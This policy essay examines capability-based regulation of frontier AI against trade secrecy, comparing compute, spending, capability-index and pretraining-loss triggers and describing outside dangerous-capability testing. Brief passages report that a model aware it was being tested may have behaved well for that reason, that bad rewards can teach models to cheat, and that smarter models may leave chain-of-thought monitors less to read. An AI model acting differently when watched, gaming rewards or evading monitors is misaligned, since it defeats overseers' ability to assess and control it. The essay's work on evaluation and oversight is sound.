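# Regulating Frontier AI by Capability While Protecting Trade Secrets

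## What capability-based regulation asks for and what developers keep secret

Under capability-based regulation, officials decide which AI systems to supervise, and how strictly, based on what those systems can do. Developers would have many duties for a model that can break into well-defended computer networks or guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and few or none for one that can only summarise emails. The approach mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a small number of companies build at great cost and mostly keep on their own servers.

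A regulator who wants to act before harm occurs has to know whether a model is dangerous. The model's developer holds most of the evidence, and the developer's commercial value lies largely in unpublished knowledge. Judging a model by its abilities is attractive because the regulator might learn what the model can do without learning how it was built.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave "frontier" its regulatory sense in *Frontier AI Regulation*, where they applied it to highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous to public safety. They chose "could" deliberately because many of their proposed precautions apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and they conceded that the definition was too loose for a statute. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead define a frontier model as one whose performance is no more than a year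 behind the best. Governments use their own labels, such as "dual-use foundation models" in a US executive order and "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the European Union, and LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cautions that these terms are not synonyms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments commonly use the amount of training computation as a proxy for a model's abilities because developers often discover those abilities only after training.

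### Rules on building, on use and on ability

Some rules concern how developers build a model. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level information about their training data, including where it came from and who owns it. Complying with such a rule, or checking compliance, requires the developer to disclose something about how it made the model.

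Other rules concern what people do with a model. An employer who screens applicants with AI software must still follow anti-discrimination law, however the software works. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as the key debate in the field, but proposes regulating large developers as companies instead. Rules on use require little knowledge of the model at first, but they tend to lead to demands for information about the model itself. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) traces this shift in algorithmic fairness, where US agencies made little headway in defining a measurable standard for discrimination and politicians turned to demanding disclosures about training data. Rules on use also apply late, and they do not cover a dangerous model that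 thieves have copied or one that a company runs only for its own staff.

A regulator applying a capability-based rule asks whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra duties or safeguards apply. Companies devised most of the existing thresholds themselves and set them out in safety frameworks, which explain how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, when it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Governments have since built on these frameworks. *California SB 53* (2025), for example, requires developers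 of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they define and assess such thresholds.

In principle, a rule based on capability requires developers to reveal the fewest secrets. OpenAI's threshold doesn't mention layers, data or training methods. An examiner can give the model tasks and count how many it completes, much as an inspector can measure a car's exhaust without seeing drawings of the engine. More generally, Musser argues that regulators can set numerical performance standards even for products whose workings stay hidden.

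Capability-based regulation does need some of the information developers keep confidential. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester has not brought it out. Trying to bring out an ability through prompts, tools or further training is called elicitation, and an outsider cannot interpret a low score without knowing how much elicitation was done. The score itself can also be commercially sensitive, because the law defines trade secrets broadly.

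### What the law counts as a trade secret

The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) sets two conditions for information to count as a trade secret under US federal law. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The owner has a claim against someone who obtains the secret by theft, bribery, misrepresentation or a breach of confidence, but not against a rival who arrives at the same knowledge independently or by reverse engineering.

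Much of what an AI company knows can meet both conditions. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) includes algorithms, model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a trained model), architecture, training data, the amount of computation, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Knowledge of failed experiments is valuable because competitors who have it can avoid repeating them. Test methods can qualify as well. Hattingh imagines a safety test so efficient, and so easy to copy once its basic premise is known, that the developer redacts the whole description. Even the fact that a developer has reached a particular capability may be a trade secret, if the company guards it and rivals would act on it. This is awkward for capability-based regulation because regulators want to know which capabilities developers have reached.

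AI companies rely on trade secrecy because copyright and patents suit them poorly. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces model weights. Patents cover precisely definable inventions that are more than abstract ideas, but Musser describes AI progress as coming mostly from better data curation, heavy spending on computation, management technique and accumulated know-how. Even when a patent is available, it may not be worthwhile. The blog post *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) notes that the patent system may publish the invention after as little as 18 months, and that the owner would struggle to detect infringement inside another company's closed model. Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, adds that a patent can take years to obtain, often longer than the technology stays commercially useful. A trade secret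 requires no application and lasts as long as the information stays secret.

A company loses its trade secret rights once the secret becomes public, whereas a patent holder can publish an invention and still own it. Forced disclosure therefore threatens an AI developer more than it would a firm that relies on patents. In the United States, it also raises a constitutional question, because courts treat trade secrets as property.

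Data on model performance can partly show how much rivals would gain from a developer's secrets. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much training computation, release date and the developer's identity each contributed to the scores. Among the best models, computation explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. Technique mattered far more among smaller models, where some developers got the same result with as little as one sixty-first of the computation that others needed. The data stop in early 2025 and rest mainly on one benchmark, and the "developer" effect includes everything that sets a company apart, even engineering skill that no leaked document would transfer. Still, the results suggest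 that a stolen technique is worth most to a company building small, cheap models, and less to one that wants to reach the frontier but lacks the chips. Stolen weights would be useful even to a company without the chips to train such a model, because the training computation has already been done.

Through distillation, a rival can capture some of a model's value without any disclosure by the developer, by training its own model on the better model's answers. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies did this to its model Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. So even a test that uses only questions and answers exposes some of that value, although an examiner's few thousand questions expose much less than paying customers can extract.

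### Who may see what, and why not

A developer can give information about a frontier model to the government, to the public or to an independent assessor, an outside body that checks the developer's safety claims using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They say assessors should read the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

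Developers have three good reasons for secrecy: protecting their commercial interests, preventing theft, and preventing misuse. California's SB 53 covers all three by letting developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Each reason justifies withholding information from different people, though the reasons are often conflated.

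Commercial secrecy is a reason to withhold information from rivals, and therefore from the public, since rivals can read anything made public. It is a weak reason to withhold information from a government official who has a duty of confidence and does not sell a competing model. For assessors, the strength of the reason depends on who else they work for. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that an evaluator with several AI companies as clients may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They suggest non-disclosure agreements and limiting each person's access to what their role requires.

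The fear of theft applies to any recipient, including officials, because even an honest recipient can have a poorly secured computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that thieves could run stolen weights without the developer's safeguards, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Every further copy adds a place to attack, which is a sound argument against sending weights to a ministry but not against sharing test scores with it.

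Developers already withhold details of how a model might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and publishing them would be reckless. But the risk of misuse doesn't justify withholding these details from a government's own weapons experts, who are best placed to judge whether the danger is real.

The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets different levels of detail for different recipients. A developer records its training computation to two significant figures for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. National authorities get only the order of magnitude, and companies that build products on the model get no figure. Signatories of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) need only consider whether to publish what they have documented.

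Developers also have motives for secrecy beyond the three reasons. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that a company may hide its training data to make copyright claims harder to bring. It may also be vague about which version of a model it submitted for testing, so that it can have a cautious version tested and sell a more useful one. To outsiders, refusing to disclose information for these reasons looks the same as refusing in order to protect a trade secret.

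### A worked example

Suppose that under the safety framework of an invented developer, Larkfield, a model crosses the cyberattack threshold if it can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended software without expert help. Larkfield's newest model comes close in the company's own tests, and a regulator must decide whether it has crossed. The example uses cyberattack because ten of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover it explicitly. Most of the needs and gains below come from Bucknall and colleagues and from Charnock and colleagues, and the conclusions about Larkfield are inferences from their work.

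| Item | Does the threshold decision need it? | What would a rival gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No copy. The tester needs to run the model, and for some tests to retrain it or look inside it on Larkfield's servers. | The whole model, without the cost of training it. |
| Architecture | No, though it can help to explain a surprising result. | Design ideas that cut the computation needed for a given performance. |
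| Data mix | In part: how much material on hacking the model saw, and whether the test questions were in it. | Methods of choosing and filtering data, and a guide to which costly datasets are worth buying. |
| Compute | No, though it may settle whether the law covers the model at all. | Little by itself; a hint about budget and efficiency. |
| Test score | Yes. | No technique, but the news that the ability is within reach and how far ahead Larkfield is. |
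| Elicitation method | Yes. A low score means little without it. | Prompts and tools that improve a model without retraining it. |
| Safeguards | Not for whether the model has crossed, but yes for whether Larkfield may then release it. | Ways to make its own model safe enough to sell. An attacker would gain more. |
| Incident logs | Seldom before release. Afterwards they can show that the test missed something. | Knowledge of Larkfield's weak points. An attacker might learn a way in. |

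The regulator does not need a copy of the weights or the architecture, which are among the things a rival would most like to have. To that extent, the case for regulating by capability holds up. Safeguards and incident logs are sensitive mainly because attackers could exploit them, so Larkfield has good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator that can store them safely.

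Regulators need to know how a developer elicited a model's capabilities, but developers have reason to keep those methods secret. Suppose Larkfield reports that its model completed 3 of 20 intrusion tasks. If its staff allowed one attempt at each task and gave the model no tools, an attacker who allowed more attempts and provided tools might get the model to complete far more. If the staff spent weeks building software that lets the model run programs, read the errors and try again, the low score is much more reassuring. The regulator cannot tell which happened without a description of the method, and that description could reveal software that may well be part of what Larkfield sells.

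Larkfield could describe its method in more or less detail. Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure for each kind of information. For a developer's internal tests, minimal disclosure means bare assertions about the results, substantial disclosure means an account of methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure means full reports and transcripts. They cite a real example of minimal disclosure, in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance reveals almost nothing a rival could use, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

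## Deciding which models are covered by measuring what they can do

Before a regulator can judge whether Larkfield's model has crossed a danger threshold, somebody has to decide whether the law applies to Larkfield. Lawmakers do this with a trigger. They choose something to measure, such as training computation, and set a level, such as 10^26 operations. They also decide who does the measuring, which may be the developer, the regulator or an independent assessor, and what duties apply to models or companies above the level. The trigger can be crude if the duties are light, since requiring an unnecessary report from a company does little harm, but it has to be much more accurate if it can stop a release.

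California's SB 53 combines its $500 million revenue test with a compute threshold. A model counts as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and officials presume that a general-purpose model above that level carries systemic risk. Neither law requires anyone to test a model's abilities to find out whether it is covered. Capability matters later, when the thresholds in the developer's own framework affect how strict the safeguards must be.

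Lawmakers could instead base coverage on what models can do, using either tests for particular dangerous abilities or a general measure of ability. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Trigger | Accuracy | Ease of gaming | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fair until about 2024, worse since. It misses much of the gain from reinforcement learning and better methods. | Moderate. Developers can dispute which computation counts. | A rough budget. Alongside a test score, it also shows how efficient the developer's methods are. |
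| Company spending or revenue | Good at finding the companies able to build a frontier model, but uninformative about any one model. | Hard where auditors check the accounts. | Very little, and nothing new if the company already publishes its accounts. |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Best in principle, because they measure the danger itself. A weak test misses it. | Easy if the developer runs the test and puts little effort into elicitation. | That the ability is within reach, and perhaps how to bring it out. |
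| General measures of ability | Good for ranking models, poor as a guide to any one danger. | Hard for an index built from many tests, easy for pretraining loss. | How far ahead the developer is, if it has not released the model. |

### Why training compute has become a weaker stand-in

Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before starting it, so duties can begin before the model exists, and disclosing the figure reveals little else. Compute also used to track ability well. Mertens and colleagues found that it explained most of the performance of the best models released up to March 2025. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research finding tied the threshold of 10^26 operations to catastrophic potential. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same threshold, and its supporters mostly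 defended it as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

The relationship between compute and ability then changed because developers changed how they train models. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens the behavior that scores well. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining took about 99 percent of the computation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason in writing before it answered. It beat other frontier models in mathematics and coding by a wide margin. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers estimated that the later training stages took 10 to 20 percent of the computation.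 A fairly small increase in compute had produced a large gain in ability.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the same shift, in which developers made little further progress by scaling up pretraining and turned to reinforcement learning on top of existing models. GPT-4.5 was an exception, but OpenAI soon retired it. Smaller models also benefited from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, yet it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Reasoning models also do better when they have longer to work on a question, and a count of training operations leaves out that computation because it happens after training.

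Better methods further weaken the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that improved software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had assumed far higher figures. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic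 data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26, so models that were among the most capable in the world in 2026 fell below the thresholds meant to identify them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25, which would probably cover many of these models. But a lower threshold also covers weaker models, and more companies can afford to exceed it each year as computation gets cheaper.

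Regulators also have to decide which operations count toward a compute threshold. Suppose Larkfield pretrains its model with 8 × 10^25 operations and spends another 1 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total, 9 × 10^25, is below California's threshold. But an older Larkfield model generated much of the training text, which took 2 × 10^25 operations. If those count, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the new model is above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several similar puzzles. A run may fail and restart from a saved version, or a model above the threshold may produce a design that lets its successor stay below it. Legislatures can define what counts in each case, but states may choose different definitions. A regulator who suspects a developer of undercounting also has to inspect the training records, which makes compute harder to measure and intrudes on the developer's methods.

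### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the rules to any company whose yearly spending on AI research or on computation exceeds a set total. They compare this to banking and insurance, where American regulators supervise the firm because its risky products change quickly. AI products also change quickly, and a finished system may combine several models with ordinary software, so no single model accounts for what the system can do. Only five to ten companies in the United States build frontier systems, which cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a spending test would find them easily.

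A company-based regime can also cover practices that aren't specific to one model, such as how a developer protects its algorithmic secrets or monitors for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. Dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect, so a rule that applies only once a danger is proven gives officials little chance to prepare. A regulator who already supervises the company can collect evidence while the danger is still uncertain.

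A spending threshold can miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of smaller models matched others' results with a small fraction of the computation, and a company like that might never reach the threshold. Revenue is a worse trigger than spending in one respect, because a laboratory funded by investors could train the strongest model in the world and sell nothing, and SB 53's duty to publish a framework would not apply to it.

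Of the four triggers, though, research spending is the least intrusive on trade secrets, because a spending total reveals no techniques and publicly traded companies already publish it. However, the total doesn't indicate how dangerous a company's models are. A regulator can use it to decide which companies to question, but still needs to know which abilities would be alarming.

### How developers word their capability thresholds

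Safety frameworks mostly define thresholds by what somebody could do with the model's help. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry also sets a fixed baseline. In the version that METR compared in December 2025, a model reaches the threshold if its help to novices is "meaningful" relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with its predecessor, small gains could add up to a large one without any single model appearing to help users much.

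OpenAI's next level, "Critical", covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, but a "Critical" model needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

This wording contains no numbers, and two competent examiners could disagree about whether help was "meaningful". Microsoft argues that the qualitative thresholds in its own framework stay flexible while the understanding of risk is still developing. The EU's code of practice is more demanding and requires developers who sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

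Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a number. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the version in force since July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its overall progress in capabilities to run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that AI's automation of the research, rather than extra compute or other inputs, caused the speed-up.

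Stating the threshold as a number has not prevented disagreement over whether Anthropic has crossed it. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, read the published findings and concluded that the company had probably crossed it already. Progress on Anthropic's internal ability index had been about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because only Anthropic has the earlier baseline and the evidence on causes, and it redacted most of what METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

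A company writes the thresholds in its own framework, measures its models against them and can revise them, a weakness that better wording cannot fix. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) for turning these commitments into "widely mandated safety bars" enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, which would leave developers like his own with less discretion. A mandatory bar would still depend on tests good enough to show when a model has reached it, and developers would have a new reason to test less rigorously. Developers could also see from a published threshold exactly where to stop to stay below it. The US government avoids that problem for cyberattack ability by classifying its threshold.

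### Measuring general ability with an index

A regulator could measure general ability instead of choosing particular dangers in advance. The best-known attempt is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can place pupils who sat different exams on the same scale. The method uses the pattern of scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. A model that does well on hard benchmarks therefore gets a high score even if it was never tested on easy ones. As models master old benchmarks, researchers can add harder ones without starting the scale again.

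The index captures gains that a compute count misses. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before, with the speedup starting in April 2024. It notes that the speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and developers' growing emphasis on reinforcement learning.

The index is an awkward trigger because a general score does not reliably indicate danger. A broadly able model may be poor at biology, while a specialised model with a modest score may be dangerous in that field. The scale is also becoming harder to keep accurate, at least for one important group of abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting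 harder to measure.

The index has the advantage that a released model's score reveals almost nothing secret, since anyone can run public benchmarks on the model. But Anthropic uses its own version, which according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mixes internal benchmarks with external ones. Outsiders can't recompute those scores without Anthropic's internal benchmark questions.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

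In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a different general measure, one that developers had long treated as among their most sensitive numbers. Pretraining loss records how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's loss is the average over the whole text:

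loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a text, its losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. The perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.83, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have an average loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Researchers often call the loss "log-perplexity" because it is the logarithm of the perplexity.

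Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence most AI techniques harness comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. If that is right, better prediction should improve a model's abilities in general, including those nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure prediction error, or loss, before reinforcement learning begins, and it is less likely than a benchmark score to reach a ceiling.

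OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, cautions that the held-out sample is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period. Mowshowitz also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement, but doubts that it is.

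*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 had already fallen to 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would enter the 0.68 to 0.70 range in less than three months and pass through it in about four.

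Pachocki openly acknowledged that publishing the figures gives "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but OpenAI judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. His acknowledgment matters for any regime that would require such figures, because it puts a leading developer on record that even a single number per model has commercial value.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The strongest evidence is that some models have nearly the same loss but very different abilities. The figures below, which 机器之心 took from the post, use Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

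| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 while the loss hardly moved, because the improvement came from reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Good prediction guarantees a certain level of ability, and later training can add much more. The table also gives some support to Pachocki, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher.

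A loss limit would also be easy to game. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 relates them, include changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, and letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. Each raises the measured loss without weakening the finished product. Customers never use the raw pretrained model, so a developer loses no sales by worsening its score. To score low on an index of finished models, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the model, and auditors would have a better chance of detecting the lie.

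Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make models more dangerous. Developers would train smaller base models and push reinforcement learning harder, and a single badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In automated audits of four Claude models that went through the later training stages together, those with larger base models behaved better. Misalignment scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well.

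Pachocki has the opposite worry, that as pretraining improves, models become much smarter even without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening and expects monitoring models to improve as well. Neither company has data showing which risk is greater.

Kaplan has the stronger argument about using loss alone as a trigger, but Pachocki never proposed that. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a score for the finished model, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The pairs in the table date mostly from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining was improving slowly. OpenAI's loss has been falling fast again since early 2026, which makes loss more informative than those pairs suggest. The relationship between loss and ability is still unsteady, though. 机器之心 cites METR's finding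 that the index did not speed up nearly as much as the loss did.

### Why the two curves cannot be compared

OpenAI's published losses fall from about 0.9 to 0.732, and Anthropic's fall from 0.313 for the first Claude in 2023 to 0.225 for an internal model of November 2026. Faisal explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Comparing the values directly would wrongly put Anthropic's oldest model far beyond the point where Pachocki expects transformative abilities.

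One difficulty with comparing models by their average loss per token is that they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one model's software divides the passage into 10 tokens and the other's divides it into 15, their average losses are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day of OpenAI's proposal, noting that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its per-token loss. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the distortion.

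The choice of text is harder to standardize. Models predict computer code more easily than conversation, and familiar code more easily than unfamiliar code. A fair comparison needs one text that no developer has trained on, which rules out most public text. OpenAI's private code suits OpenAI's purpose, but rivals could use the same sample only if OpenAI gave them its source code. A neutral body could keep a text secret and run every model on it, if developers let it run their raw pretrained models. A regulator who wants a common loss limit therefore needs deeper access to each developer's systems than such a simple measure suggests.

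### Figures about the company's research

Loss and index scores describe a model, whereas Anthropic tried in September 2026 to publish figures about how a developer builds models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures: how much AI research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees what its AI agents do, and how it allocates its compute. The stated purpose is to show the public, governments and third parties what happens inside the labs. Anthropic also invited other developers to take the same measurements.

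The headline figure was that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). The word "led" matters because the company is concerned about a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that makes the consequential decisions, such as where to take the research next, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Anthropic measures oversight because agents now delegate dozens of tasks to other agents. It measures compute because the allocation shows where a developer is putting its effort, and compute is among the inputs that outsiders can most easily verify.

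These are more informative than an earlier figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. That figure doesn't show how much of the code advanced the research. But the newer measures depend heavily on how the company sorts its activities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address this problem for compute by seeking a definition that holds up when companies relabel their work to escape a limit. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. With a looser definition, Larkfield could relabel half of its capability research as product development and report that capability research used a smaller share of its compute.

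### How much an aggregate gives away

Rivals cannot learn a technique from an aggregate such as "26 percent", but they can learn what is possible and where to look. For example, OpenAI's loss curve is nearly flat for three years and then turns sharply downward in early 2026. A competitor can infer that a change to OpenAI's pretraining worked at about that time, and may reassign its own researchers accordingly.

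Aggregate figures also reveal more when combined. Comparing a model's index score with its loss indicates how much of its ability came from the later stages of training, and comparing the score with compute indicates how efficient the developer's methods are. In early December 2026, Anthropic published loss figures, index scores and a ceiling on the compute behind most of its 2026 models within about a day. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts also showed an unreleased model scoring 186.3, against 179.4 for its best released model. Competitors learned how far ahead Anthropic was, and so did the public and every government, which otherwise had no way to know that the model existed.

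Developers' behaviour is an uncertain guide to how much disclosure harms them. When METR published its assessment in November, Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who had no inside knowledge but suspected that the redacted evidence included Anthropic's loss figures. If so, the company kept them secret on 5 November and released them on 4 December, after OpenAI had published its own. That would suggest that a developer's objection to disclosure depends partly on whether its rivals also disclose, which is an argument for a rule that binds all of them at once.

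A trigger requires knowing only whether a model is above or below a level, which is far less information than a published curve. The EU already gives different recipients its compute figures at different precision. A regulator could do the same with loss or an index score, receiving the exact number in confidence and announcing only that a model had crossed the line. The public would then have to trust whoever took the measurement. For example, to recompute Anthropic's 26 percent, an outsider would need records of what its researchers and agents worked on and who made the decisions, and those records would contain research ideas that can't be learned from the percentage.

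## What outside testing can show without seeing inside the model

Losses, index scores and research metrics all reach the regulator through the developer. A regulator who could judge a model by giving it tasks would need to trust the developer less and would learn little about the developer's methods. Such testing requires only black-box access, which means sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. The tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they provide much weaker evidence that it lacks one, which is what a developer usually hopes to establish before a release.

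### From choosing tasks to reaching a verdict

Suppose the regulator hires an outside evaluator to find out whether Larkfield's model has crossed the company's cyberattack threshold. The evaluator first turns the wording of the threshold into tasks. It might build 20 practice networks and hide a file in each that the model can reach only by breaking in, so that it is clear whether an attempt succeeded. The networks have to resemble real targets, or a success would reveal little about the danger outside the laboratory. They also have to be new, because a model that was trained on the solutions might repeat them.

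The evaluator then needs to ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse requests. Larkfield's commercial product refuses many hacking requests, and a scoring program counts a refusal as a failure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that covers models with systemic risk, says that evaluation teams should have access to helpful-only versions.

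Next, the evaluator elicits the model's capabilities by giving it tools and deciding how long it may work and how many times it may try. The EU code requires developers who sign it to at least match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage and the tools that the model is likely to have in ordinary use. After the runs, the evaluator's staff read the transcripts to check for software bugs and refusals, which can make a model look less capable than it is, and for unintended shortcuts, which can make it look more capable. They then compare the results with the threshold and give a verdict, stating how confident they are in it.

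The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or rerun tests that went wrong.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If Larkfield's model breaks into even one of the networks and the transcript shows no shortcut, the model can break into at least that kind of network. Larkfield could still argue that the network was unrealistically easy. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools, prompts and time that this evaluator gave it.

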